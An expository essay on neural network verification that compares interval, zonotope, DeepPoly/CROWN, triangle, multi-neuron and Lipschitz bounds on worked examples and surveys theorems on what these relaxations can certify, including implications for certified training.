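# How loose over-approximations shape which AI behaviours can be certified

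## What a certificate proves and where its looseness comes from

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove that a neural network behaves within stated limits. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show). Engineers usually judge a network by running it on thousands of examples and counting the mistakes, which leaves all other inputs untested. A certificate is a proof that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, and that set can be infinite.

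People want proofs because networks that classify images well can change their answer when somebody alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a search for such alterations can miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a standard attack, with 200 search steps and ten restarts, failed to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

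Working out exactly what a network can output over a whole set of inputs usually takes too much computing time, so most methods compute a simpler, larger set that contains every true output. This larger set is called a relaxation, or an over-approximation. It also contains outputs that the network never produces, and if one of those violates the condition being proved, the proof fails even if the network satisfies it. This problem is far worse for some networks than others. Requiring certificates may therefore unintentionally favour certain networks, perhaps those that compute simpler or smoother functions, or those with particular weights or a particular architecture. If so, requiring proofs for capable AI systems would also restrict what those systems can be like.

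### Certificates, soundness and completeness

The usual input set for an image classifier contains every image in which no pixel differs from a given original by more than a number ε, the radius. (This measures distance in the "maximum norm", where the size of a change is that of its largest component.) On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a common radius is 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness scale. A network is robust at that image and radius if the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the set. This does not imply robustness to larger changes or at other images. Researchers report two percentages for a whole test collection. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof exists that the network gives the correct class everywhere within the radius.

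Certificates can also cover properties other than robustness. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which should turn the plane right when an intruder approaches from the left. The property has to be stated mathematically, and nobody can do that for what a cat looks like, so nobody can certify that a network recognises cats correctly in general. Robustness gets most of the attention because it is easy to state.

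A verifier is a program that looks for these proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every statement it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true statement of its kind. A method is sound if it computes a set containing all the actual outputs and certifies only when that whole set meets the condition. Completeness can require a lot of computation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete and that the running time of verification algorithms grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. An early complete solver could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. Incomplete methods are much faster, but they can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false".

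The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them changes the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that pass verification and then behave incorrectly on particular hardware. This problem is separate from looseness, since it allows a bad network to be certified rather than preventing good ones from being certified.

A certification method can fail to prove a property that is true. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that should prefer class 1 to class 2 throughout a square of inputs. The network is robust, because the score of class 2 minus the score of class 1 never rises above −0.3. But the bounding method that needs the least computation gives an upper bound of 0.6 on this difference. Certification requires an upper bound below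 zero, so the method can't certify the network, though this failure doesn't show that the network isn't robust. The gap between the computed bounds and the true output range is the looseness.

### One function, five sets of bounds

The networks in most of this research alternate two steps. An affine step multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds constants, v = Wx + b. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") step then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Suppose a method has established that a neuron's incoming value v lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU changes nothing over the whole input set, and if u is at most 0, the neuron always outputs 0. Both cases are easy to handle, but it is harder to handle an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, which outputs 0 for some inputs and v for others.

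A function with a single unstable neuron is enough to compare the main methods. Let x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and let the network compute the larger of the two as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The first affine step produces x − y and y. ReLU then acts on both, leaving y unchanged because it is never negative, and a last affine step adds the results. The sum is the larger of x and y, because ReLU turns x − y into zero unless x exceeds y. The true output range is [0, 1].

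#### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores one lower and one upper limit per neuron. For an affine step it is convenient to write each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. The rule is then

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. For a ReLU step, [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal and colleagues put the total cost at about two ordinary runs of the network, which makes IBP the cheapest method in common use.

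In the example, x − y lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Adding y, which also lies in [0, 1], gives [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 combines ReLU(x − y) = 1, which requires y = 0, with y = 1. No input satisfies both, but IBP bounds the two terms separately, which loses the fact that both depend on the same y. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x) and so always outputs 0. For x between 0 and 1, IBP returns [−1, 1]. That network has no ReLU, so IBP can lose precision in the affine steps alone.

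Mao and colleagues measure this loss by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means IBP loses nothing. The tightness is 1/2 for max on the unit square and 0 for x + (−x).

#### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. The inputs become x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. An affine step combines the coefficients without losing precision, so x − y is 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, and x + (−x) is exactly 0. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the rule for affine steps in matrix form.

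Stable neurons also cost nothing. For an unstable one the method replaces the bent ReLU graph with a sloping band:

ReLU(v) → λv + η + η·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and η = u(1 − λ)/2.

Each unstable neuron adds one new error term, which stands for the approximation error, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.25, and ReLU(x − y) becomes 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. Adding y gives

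0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃,

which ranges over [0, 1.5]. Half of y's error term has cancelled, which is exactly what IBP could not manage. The remaining excess sits at x = y = 1. There x − y is 0 and the true ReLU adds nothing, but the band allows anything up to 0.5.

Intervals sometimes give tighter bounds than zonotopes. For a single ReLU with input between −1 and 1, the zonotope's band extends below zero, so its output bounds are [−0.5, 1], while interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the exact range, [0, 1].

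#### DeepPoly and CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, is mathematically the same method as DeepPoly. It stores a linear function above each neuron and another below it. For an unstable neuron the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, and the lower line is one of two candidates:

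ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), and ReLU(v) ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise ReLU(v) ≥ v.

The choice of lower line keeps the enclosed area small. The method then works backwards from the output, which is called backsubstitution. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure step by step. To get an upper bound, the method replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + c, whose largest value on a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is a·x₀ + c + ε Σ|aᵢ|.

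In the example, DeepPoly's upper bound is y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. Its lower bound is y + 0, which is at least 0, so the range is again [0, 1.5]. A zonotope must use the same slope for its upper and lower lines. DeepPoly can use different slopes, but this only helps with the lower bound, and in this network all the excess is in the upper bound.

#### The triangle relaxation

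The triangle relaxation keeps both candidate lower lines along with the upper one:

ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU. Finding the output range now requires solving a linear program (maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities), which takes considerably more computation than backsubstitution. In the example, the lower side becomes exact, since the output is at least y and at least x. The upper line is unchanged, so the range is still [0, 1.5].

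The remaining loss comes from treating the neuron as a function of the single number x − y. That number is 0 wherever x equals y, and the triangle permits the same excess of 0.5 at all those points. Bounding the neuron in terms of both x and y is tighter. Because x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, so the output y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations that bound a neuron over its inputs jointly, and for this network they recover the exact range. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyse any finite ReLU network that computes max, so rewriting this network would not make the triangle exact.

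*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large family of fast methods, including IBP, zonotopes and CROWN, can never give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. Its experiments used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how tight the triangle relaxation itself is. On networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, the smallest change with which an attack fooled the network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the triangle relaxation could certify. The true safe radius lies between the certified radius and the size of that change.

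#### A product of Lipschitz constants

The last method bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, without considering individual neurons. Multiplying the constants of successive steps gives an upper bound on the constant of their composition. ReLU contributes a factor of 1 because it never increases the distance between two inputs. In the maximum norm, the constant of an affine step is the largest row sum of |W|.

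The first step of the example has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the last step has the row (1, 1). Each step therefore has a constant of 2, and their product is 4. The true constant is 1, because changing x and y by at most δ changes the larger of them by at most δ. The unit square has centre (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5, and radius 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.5 ± 4 × 0.5, or [−1.5, 2.5].

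That bound is looser than IBP's because a single number now describes a whole layer. Multiplying the two factors of 2 assumes that both worst cases happen together. The first occurs when x rises by δ and y falls by δ, which raises x − y by 2δ. The second would require both incoming numbers, x − y and y, to move by 2δ in the same direction, but y moves by only δ, and in the opposite direction.

The method is attractive because it gives a simple rule for certificates. Let the margin g be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, and let L bound g's Lipschitz constant. Then g stays positive for every change to the input x smaller than g(x)/L, so g(x)/L is a certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the version in which L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network's whole score vector under Euclidean distance. The divisor is then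 √2·L, because the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector. Once L is known, each certificate takes one run of the network and a division.

Overestimating L shrinks the certified radius in proportion. Suppose the claim is that max(x, y) stays below 1.2. The margin at the centre of the square is 0.7. With the true constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.7, more than the 0.5 needed to cover the square. With the product of 4, it is 0.175, which is too small. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each part of the approximation loosens the bound on a real network trained without special regularisation. Using the product instead of the network's actual global constant loosened the bound by a factor of about 40. Using the global constant instead of the local one near each image loosened it by a factor of only 1.13.

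All of the upper limits in the following table hold for the max network. Which of them has a proof depends on the method.

| Method | Computed range | "At most 1.2" | "At most 1.6" | "At most 2.1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | [0, 1] | proved | proved | proved |
| Triangle, DeepPoly/CROWN, zonotope | [0, 1.5] | unknown | proved | proved |
| IBP | [0, 2] | unknown | unknown | proved |
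| Product of layer constants | [−1.5, 2.5] | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Zonotopes, DeepPoly and the triangle lose precision only at unstable neurons, so they return the exact range when every neuron is stable over the input set. IBP and the product of constants can be loose even for a purely linear network. Branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until the relaxation settles each one, works because splitting can make unstable neurons stable. Splitting along the line x = y makes the only unstable neuron stable on each side.

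### Training on attacks and training on bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. Training for robustness aims to reduce the worst loss anywhere within the radius, which is as hard to compute as exact verification. Adversarial training approximates this worst loss by using an attack to search the input set for a damaging change at each step, then correcting the network on the altered example. The attack may miss a more damaging change, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst case. The resulting networks usually withstand attacks like those used in training, but there is no proof that they withstand others.

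Certified training approximates the worst loss wholly or partly from above. A relaxation bounds all the scores, and the training loss uses the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for each of its rivals. Reducing this loss makes the network more robust and also tightens its bounds, because both lower the computed worst case. Gowal and colleagues found that training needs to start with a radius of zero and increase it slowly. The most successful relaxation for this purpose has been IBP, even though it is the loosest, for reasons explained later. More recent methods combine the loss from an attack with the IBP loss, using a weight α that runs from 0 (attack only) to 1 (IBP only). Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out that such a mixture is no longer a sound bound. The training loss therefore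 proves nothing about the network, and a verifier has to check it after training.

### The price of robustness and the price of a proof

Certified networks have lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks. Some of this loss comes from the robustness requirement itself and would remain even if the bounds were exact. If two photographs of different objects lie within 2ε of each other, their input sets overlap, and no classifier can be robust at both. A robust network also has to ignore faint pixel patterns that help predict the class but that a change of size ε can erase.

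Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its standard accuracy more than training for robustness alone. Adversarially trained networks give a rough way to separate the two effects, because they are trained for robustness but not for tight bounds. De Palma reports that they have markedly better standard accuracy than certifiably trained networks and also resist attacks better, but that verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time. So the drop in accuracy from an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one mostly reflects robustness, and the further drop to a certifiably trained one mostly reflects the need for a proof.

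"Mostly" is doing some work there. An adversarially trained network may be less robust than it looks, like the one that read an eight as a two, and then part of the second drop really belongs to robustness. Training on bounds may also get stuck on poor weights when better ones exist, in which case the fault lies with the optimisation and the bounds are only indirectly to blame. For one finished network the accounting is cleaner:

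certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ standard accuracy.

A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack means that the bounds are loose or the attack is weak. Only a complete verifier can determine which, and only on networks small enough for it to finish. Both accuracies describe only the network being tested, so they don't measure any accuracy lost in training to make the bounds tight.

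### Functions, encodings and architectures

We can ask whether looseness favours some behaviours over others at three levels, and it is easy to mistake an answer at one level for an answer at another.

A relaxation may be unable to analyse a function precisely, whichever network computes it. Baader and colleagues call an analysis precise if its bounds equal the function's true range on every input box. They say a relaxation can express a function if at least one network computes that function and has a precise analysis. The triangle relaxation cannot express max, so every network that computes max lacks a precise analysis under it, however the network was trained.

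Looseness also depends on the encoding, which is the particular network used to compute a function. Every function that a ReLU network can compute has many encodings. For example, the network x + (−x) and a network whose weights are all zero compute the same function, but IBP gives loose bounds for the first and exact bounds for the second. Mao and colleagues explain the difference for two linear layers. The true output width depends on |W₂W₁|, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel, while the IBP width depends on |W₂||W₁|, which prevents cancellation by taking absolute values first. The two widths agree when all the contributions to each entry have the same sign. A verifier may therefore reject a network because of how its weights encode a behaviour, and another network with identical behaviour might pass.

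A network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) determines which encodings of a function are available, and training selects one of them. Training may not find a tightly analysable network even if one exists. Findings about architecture and training are mostly experimental and depend on current methods, so if deep, narrow networks get poor certificates now, a better training method might change that. By contrast, a theorem that some function has no encoding that a given relaxation can analyse exactly holds whenever that relaxation is used. The only ways around it are to accept a small error, switch to a tighter relaxation or split the problem into cases.

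## Theorems on what interval and convex relaxations can certify

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, asked whether certified training can ever succeed. At the time, the best certified network for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 had a standard accuracy of 49.49 per cent and a certified accuracy of 32.04 per cent, while ordinary networks classified more than 95 per cent of test images correctly. The gap might have existed because researchers had not found the right training method, or because no network is both accurate and easy to certify, in which case better training can't help. Experiments can't rule out the second explanation, but a theorem can, because it covers networks that nobody knows how to train.

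Several theorems on what interval and convex relaxations can certify seem at first to contradict each other. One shows that almost any function can be encoded so that interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds it as closely as desired. Another shows that no network lets IBP fully certify a dataset of three points.

### Every continuous function has an encoding that IBP bounds closely

Take a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose an error δ. Baader and colleagues prove that some ReLU network n has the following property. For every box B of inputs in the set, with true range [l, u] of f on B, the IBP range n#(B) satisfies

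[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

A single point counts as a box, so n also approximates f itself. The classical universal approximation theorem already guarantees that such a network exists. The new result is that IBP, run on n, comes within δ of the true range of f on every box. The triangle and multi-neuron relaxations are never looser than IBP, so the new result covers them too.

For example, the obvious encoding of the absolute value function is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] each term lies in [0, 1], so IBP returns [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

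A better encoding cuts the graph of |x| horizontally into ten slices, each 0.1 tall. Each slice gets a ramp r(x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from the bottom of the slice to the top, and its mirror image r(−x). The network adds the two ramps, caps the sum at 1 with one more ReLU (using min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z)), multiplies by 0.1 and adds up the slices. The cap never changes the output, because x and −x can't both be positive, so the network still computes |x| exactly on [−1, 1]. But the cap limits IBP's upper bound for each slice to 0.1, so IBP returns [0, 1].

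Some error remains on boxes whose two ends both fall partway through the same slice. On [−0.05, 0.05], both ramps of the lowest slice reach 0.5, so IBP adds them to get 1 and gives an upper bound of 0.1 instead of 0.05. This error of 0.05 is the largest possible with ten slices. The largest error is always half the height of a slice, so thinner slices reduce it.

The ramps themselves cost nothing in precision. Baader and colleagues give the encoding in their 2023 paper on convex relaxations. A ramp that starts at s and rises to 1 over a width h is

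1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − s)/h).

In a ramp built from two nested ReLUs, the inner ReLU raises values below 0 to 0, and the outer one caps values at 1. There is only one path from input to output, so IBP never combines two quantities that both depend on x, and the range it computes is exact. The range stays exact when rising ramps are added, because they are all lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end. Every rising piecewise linear function of one variable is a constant plus a sum of such ramps, and falling functions work the same way. IBP can therefore be exact for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, however steep.

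For functions of many variables, the 2019 proof uses slices of height δ/2 and a grid fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. For each slice, it covers the region where f is well above the slice with grid boxes and places a "bump" on each one. A bump equals 1 on its grid box and drops to 0 before the next grid line, and its IBP range stays within [0, 1]. The network adds the bumps of a slice and caps the sum at 1. If f is well above the slice throughout an input box, at least one bump is exactly 1 there, and the cap removes whatever the other bumps add. Only slices near the top or bottom of the true range can add error, at most two at each end, so each end of the computed range is off by at most δ.

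Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem from ReLU to activation functions they call squashable. A function is squashable if it rises from one finite limit to another, like the sigmoid, or if a network can use it to build a function that does. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1.

They also apply the theorem to classifiers. Suppose a two-class classifier is robust at radius ε around each image in a finite collection, and its score never touches the decision threshold within that radius of any image. The score then has a smallest distance from the threshold, and the theorem applies with any δ below that distance. The resulting network classifies every image in the collection as the original did, and IBP certifies all of them at radius ε. If researchers can't find such a network, either their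 networks are too small or their training method isn't good enough.

### Finding such an encoding is hard

The construction is impractical at realistic sizes. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of ReLUs needed for one bump from 10m − 3 to 4m + 2, where m is the number of inputs, but the number of grid boxes grows exponentially with m. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid that cuts each axis in half has 2³⁰⁷² boxes, or about 10⁹²⁵.

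A cleverer construction might avoid the grid, so they studied how hard the problem is for any method. Their result concerns a task called range approximation. Let f be a neural network with squashable activations that takes m inputs between 0 and 1 and gives an output between 0 and 1, and let [l, u] be its true range. The task is to find numbers a ≤ b such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

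- If δ ≥ 1/2, the task is trivial, because a = b = 1/2 always works.
- If δ < 1/2, it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.
- If δ < 1/2, the network runs in polynomial time and the inputs have finite precision, it is also "Δ₂-intermediate". This means that it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP and lies within Σ₂ ∩ Π₂, a class one level further up the hierarchy of complexity classes.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the same for "no" answers. (Wang and colleagues write Δ₂ for Σ₂ ∩ Π₂, while most textbooks reserve that symbol for a possibly smaller class.)

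The NP-hardness proof translates a logical formula into a network whose maximum output exceeds 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and is at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. An algorithm that approximates the network's range to within δ can therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied. Deciding this is the standard example of a problem with no known fast algorithm. A similar translation proves coNP-hardness.

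If IBP bounds a network to within δ, a single run of IBP over all the inputs solves range approximation for that network. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can rewrite an arbitrary network as one that IBP bounds to within δ, even when δ is as large as 0.4.

That is a worst-case result about rewriting existing networks. Certified training doesn't start from a finished network, and the functions people care about may be easier than ones that encode logic puzzles. The result also concerns the time it takes to find the encoding and doesn't settle how large the encoding must be. Small encodings with tight IBP bounds may therefore exist for many useful functions and still be hard to find.

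### Three points that IBP can't fully certify

The three-point dataset comes from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). The points −2 and 2 belong to a negative class and the point 0 to a positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier such as 1 − |x| can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

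Suppose such a network f existed. It would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Their main theorem implies that when a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the IBP range for some interval strictly between them includes that output. So some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has an IBP range containing 0. That interval lies inside [−r, r] for some r < 1, and IBP can't prove that the output is positive on [−r, r].

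The theorem is easiest to understand at a point where the network adds two numbers p and q that both depend on x. Suppose p + q equals 0 both at x = −1 and at x = 1. Then the average of the two values of p and the average of the two values of q also add up to 0. If p differs between the two ends, both averages lie strictly inside the intervals that IBP has computed for p and q, and they stay inside if the input interval shrinks slightly. IBP treats p and q as independent, so it allows both averages at once. (If p is the same at both ends, the argument moves back to an earlier part of the network.)

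This doesn't rule out any single radius below 1. Let s be a ramp that rises from 0 at −t to 1 at t, and consider

f(x) = 2s(x + 1) − 2s(x − 1) − 1.

Both ramps are flat within 1 − t of each of the three points, so IBP returns exactly −1 or 1 there. With t = 0.01, four ReLUs are enough for IBP to certify all three points at radius 0.99. The obvious encoding of the smoother function 1 − |x| is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its IBP lower bound on [−ε, ε] is 1 − 2ε, so IBP certifies the middle point only at radii below 0.5.

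The positive and negative theorems are therefore compatible. For |x|, the sliced encoding can make the IBP error arbitrarily small, but because |−1| = |1|, no encoding makes it zero on every box. The impossibility result affects only properties that leave no slack.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the accuracy gap between certified and ordinary networks. I don't think it is enough to explain the gap, because a benchmark tests one fixed radius. If a classifier is robust at that radius with any margin, the 2019 theorem guarantees that there is a network that IBP certifies at the same radius.

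### One hidden layer and nine alternating points

Using a single hidden layer limits what IBP can certify, even at modest radii. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. They prove that, for any α up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can output exactly these labels and also let IBP certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of the points at radius α. This threshold is 9 points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1.

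Yet one hidden layer is enough for robustness itself. The network can assign each point a triangular hat function, built from three ReLUs, that points up or down depending on the point's label. The sum of these functions is a zigzag that classifies any number of points correctly at every radius below 1.

IBP fails on such networks because it ignores cancellation between slopes. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU contributes the same slope for the rest of the line once it switches on, so to turn the function around, the network has to add ReLUs whose slopes cancel the earlier ones. The true slope of the zigzag never exceeds 1 in size, but IBP adds the absolute values of all the active slopes, and this sum grows along the row of points until it exceeds 2/α at one end. An input interval of half-width α then produces an output interval that contains both positive and negative values.

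A second hidden layer solves the problem. The two-ReLU ramp is flat after it rises, so it adds nothing to the bounds further along. Eight ramps, or 16 ReLUs in two layers, let IBP certify the nine points at radius 0.5.

The impossibility proofs also depend on the activation function. They extend to bounded monotone activations, but not to activations such as |x|, which IBP bounds exactly in a single neuron. In preliminary experiments, though, Mirman and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with functions like |x| made networks no easier to train or certify.

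### Finite precision removes the impossibility

Computers can represent only finitely many numbers. If every input had to be a multiple of 0.1, for example, no box could end partway through a slice, and the ten-slice encoding of |x| would be exact on every box.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a general version of this for floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors included. For any function of inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose IBP range on every box matches the true range of the function rounded to floating-point values. So for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions on the chosen inputs and that IBP certifies. The network can use only additions and multiplications, without a ReLU, because rounding makes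 an otherwise linear computation nonlinear.

The proof requires fitting each of the finitely many boxes, so it offers no practical way to build an image classifier. It also assumes a fixed order of addition, which real hardware doesn't always follow. Still, it settles what IBP can do in principle on actual machines. The impossibility for three points depends on real numbers having infinitely many digits.

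### What tighter relaxations add

In 2023, Baader and colleagues studied which piecewise linear functions each relaxation can express with exact bounds on every box. The table shows their results, along with earlier results on IBP.

| Relaxation | Monotone, one variable | Convex, one variable | Any, one variable | Monotone and convex, several variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | not all | no | not all |
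| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open | not all |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | not all |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

IBP can give looser bounds than the other relaxations on convex functions. One example is |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x) from above by (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) by (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to 1, the exact maximum of |x|. IBP instead adds the largest value of each bound and gets 2.

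A tighter relaxation also gives exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. For example, −x + 2ReLU(x) is another way to compute |x|. On [−1, 1], a version of DeepPoly that always uses zero as the lower line for ReLU gives this network a lower bound of −1, whereas the triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, 0 and x, and gives the exact bound of 0.

A convex function with n straight pieces has n − 1 kinks, and the ReLU that makes each kink can open to the left or right. That gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ encodings, or 1,024 for a function with 11 pieces. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. Baader and colleagues prove that the zero-line version of DeepPoly is exact for only one, in which every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum. They suggest that training with a tighter relaxation could therefore search a larger set of usable networks, if gradient-based training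 is effective with that relaxation.

The last column of the table rests on the triangle relaxation's failure on max(x, y). The proof that no finite ReLU encoding avoids this failure has four steps:

1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each. So somewhere on the line x = y there is a point with a small neighbourhood in which every neuron is always on, always off, or switches exactly at x = y.
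2. In that neighbourhood, a network with a single ReLU, b + w₁x + w₂y + αReLU(x − y), can replace the whole network, and its triangle bounds are at least as tight.
3. The replacement has to compute max, which forces it to be y + ReLU(x − y).
4. On a square with its diagonal on the line x = y, the triangle upper bound for this network is too high by half the side of the square.

All single-neuron relaxations are at least as loose as the triangle, so they fail too. But the proof establishes failure only on small squares, and a more elaborate encoding can make those squares smaller. The impossibility result is therefore consistent with the 2019 theorem, which guarantees encodings of max with an error below any chosen δ.

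The exact range of max on a box is also easy to find by other means. The function never decreases when x or y increases, so its minimum is at the lower-left corner and its maximum is at the upper-right. Evaluating it at those two corners gives the exact range, but this method requires already knowing that the function is monotone.

### Bounding a whole layer at once

Multi-neuron relaxations bound a neuron together with other quantities in its layer, which lets them handle max(x, y) exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) examines a version that computes, after each layer, the smallest convex set containing every combination of the layer's inputs and outputs. No method that works through a network one layer at a time with convex sets can be tighter.

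Their counterexample has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The points (u₁, u₂) that the first layer can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the other from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The output is the horizontal plus the vertical distance from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1), and its true minimum over these points is 1.

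The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), the tips of the whiskers. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. The analysis of the later layers uses only this convex set, so it cannot exclude that point. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0, and the method cannot prove the true statement that the output is at least 0.5.

The error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the last layer's weights by T raises the true minimum to T and leaves the computed bound at or below 0. Scaling also stretches the true range, so this alone isn't very worrying. Mao and colleagues also prove a more serious result, that the computed range can be arbitrarily many times wider than the true one. The first part of their network has outputs that trace a bent line, and the second part is nearly zero along that line but large elsewhere in its convex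 hull, so the true output hardly varies while the computed range can be made as wide as desired.

Relaxations can also bound a window of several consecutive layers together. Mao and colleagues prove that this still isn't enough if the window covers any fixed fraction of the network's depth below 100 per cent. They insert layers that copy their inputs, adding enough of them that no window reaches from the first part of the network to the second. In the whisker example, with a window of 90 per cent of the depth, 55 copying layers are enough (counting affine and ReLU steps separately). Only a window that spans the entire network is always exact, and computing its convex hull amounts to solving the original problem. They call this limit the universal convex barrier. It extends to sigmoid and tanh networks, and they have checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

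However, the copying layers don't change the function. Without them, the same 90 per cent window covers both ReLU layers of the whisker example and gives the exact minimum of 1. The barrier means that every incomplete window fails on some network, but the method may still work on a different network that computes the same function.

### Added neurons or a divided input set

Mao and colleagues offer two ways to restore exact bounds. One is to add neurons that clip the output. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y on the chosen input set. The network then returns

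m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

On that input set this equals y, so the behaviour stays the same. A relaxation that bounds the two new ReLUs together can bound their difference between 0 and n − m, which gives exactly the range [m, n]. However, whoever adds the neurons must already know m and n, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method impractical.

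They nevertheless present it as something that no single-neuron relaxation can match, citing the impossibility for max. But that impossibility concerns exact bounds on every box, while the clip works for one chosen input set. On one chosen set even IBP can be exact, if the two ReLUs are nested:

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

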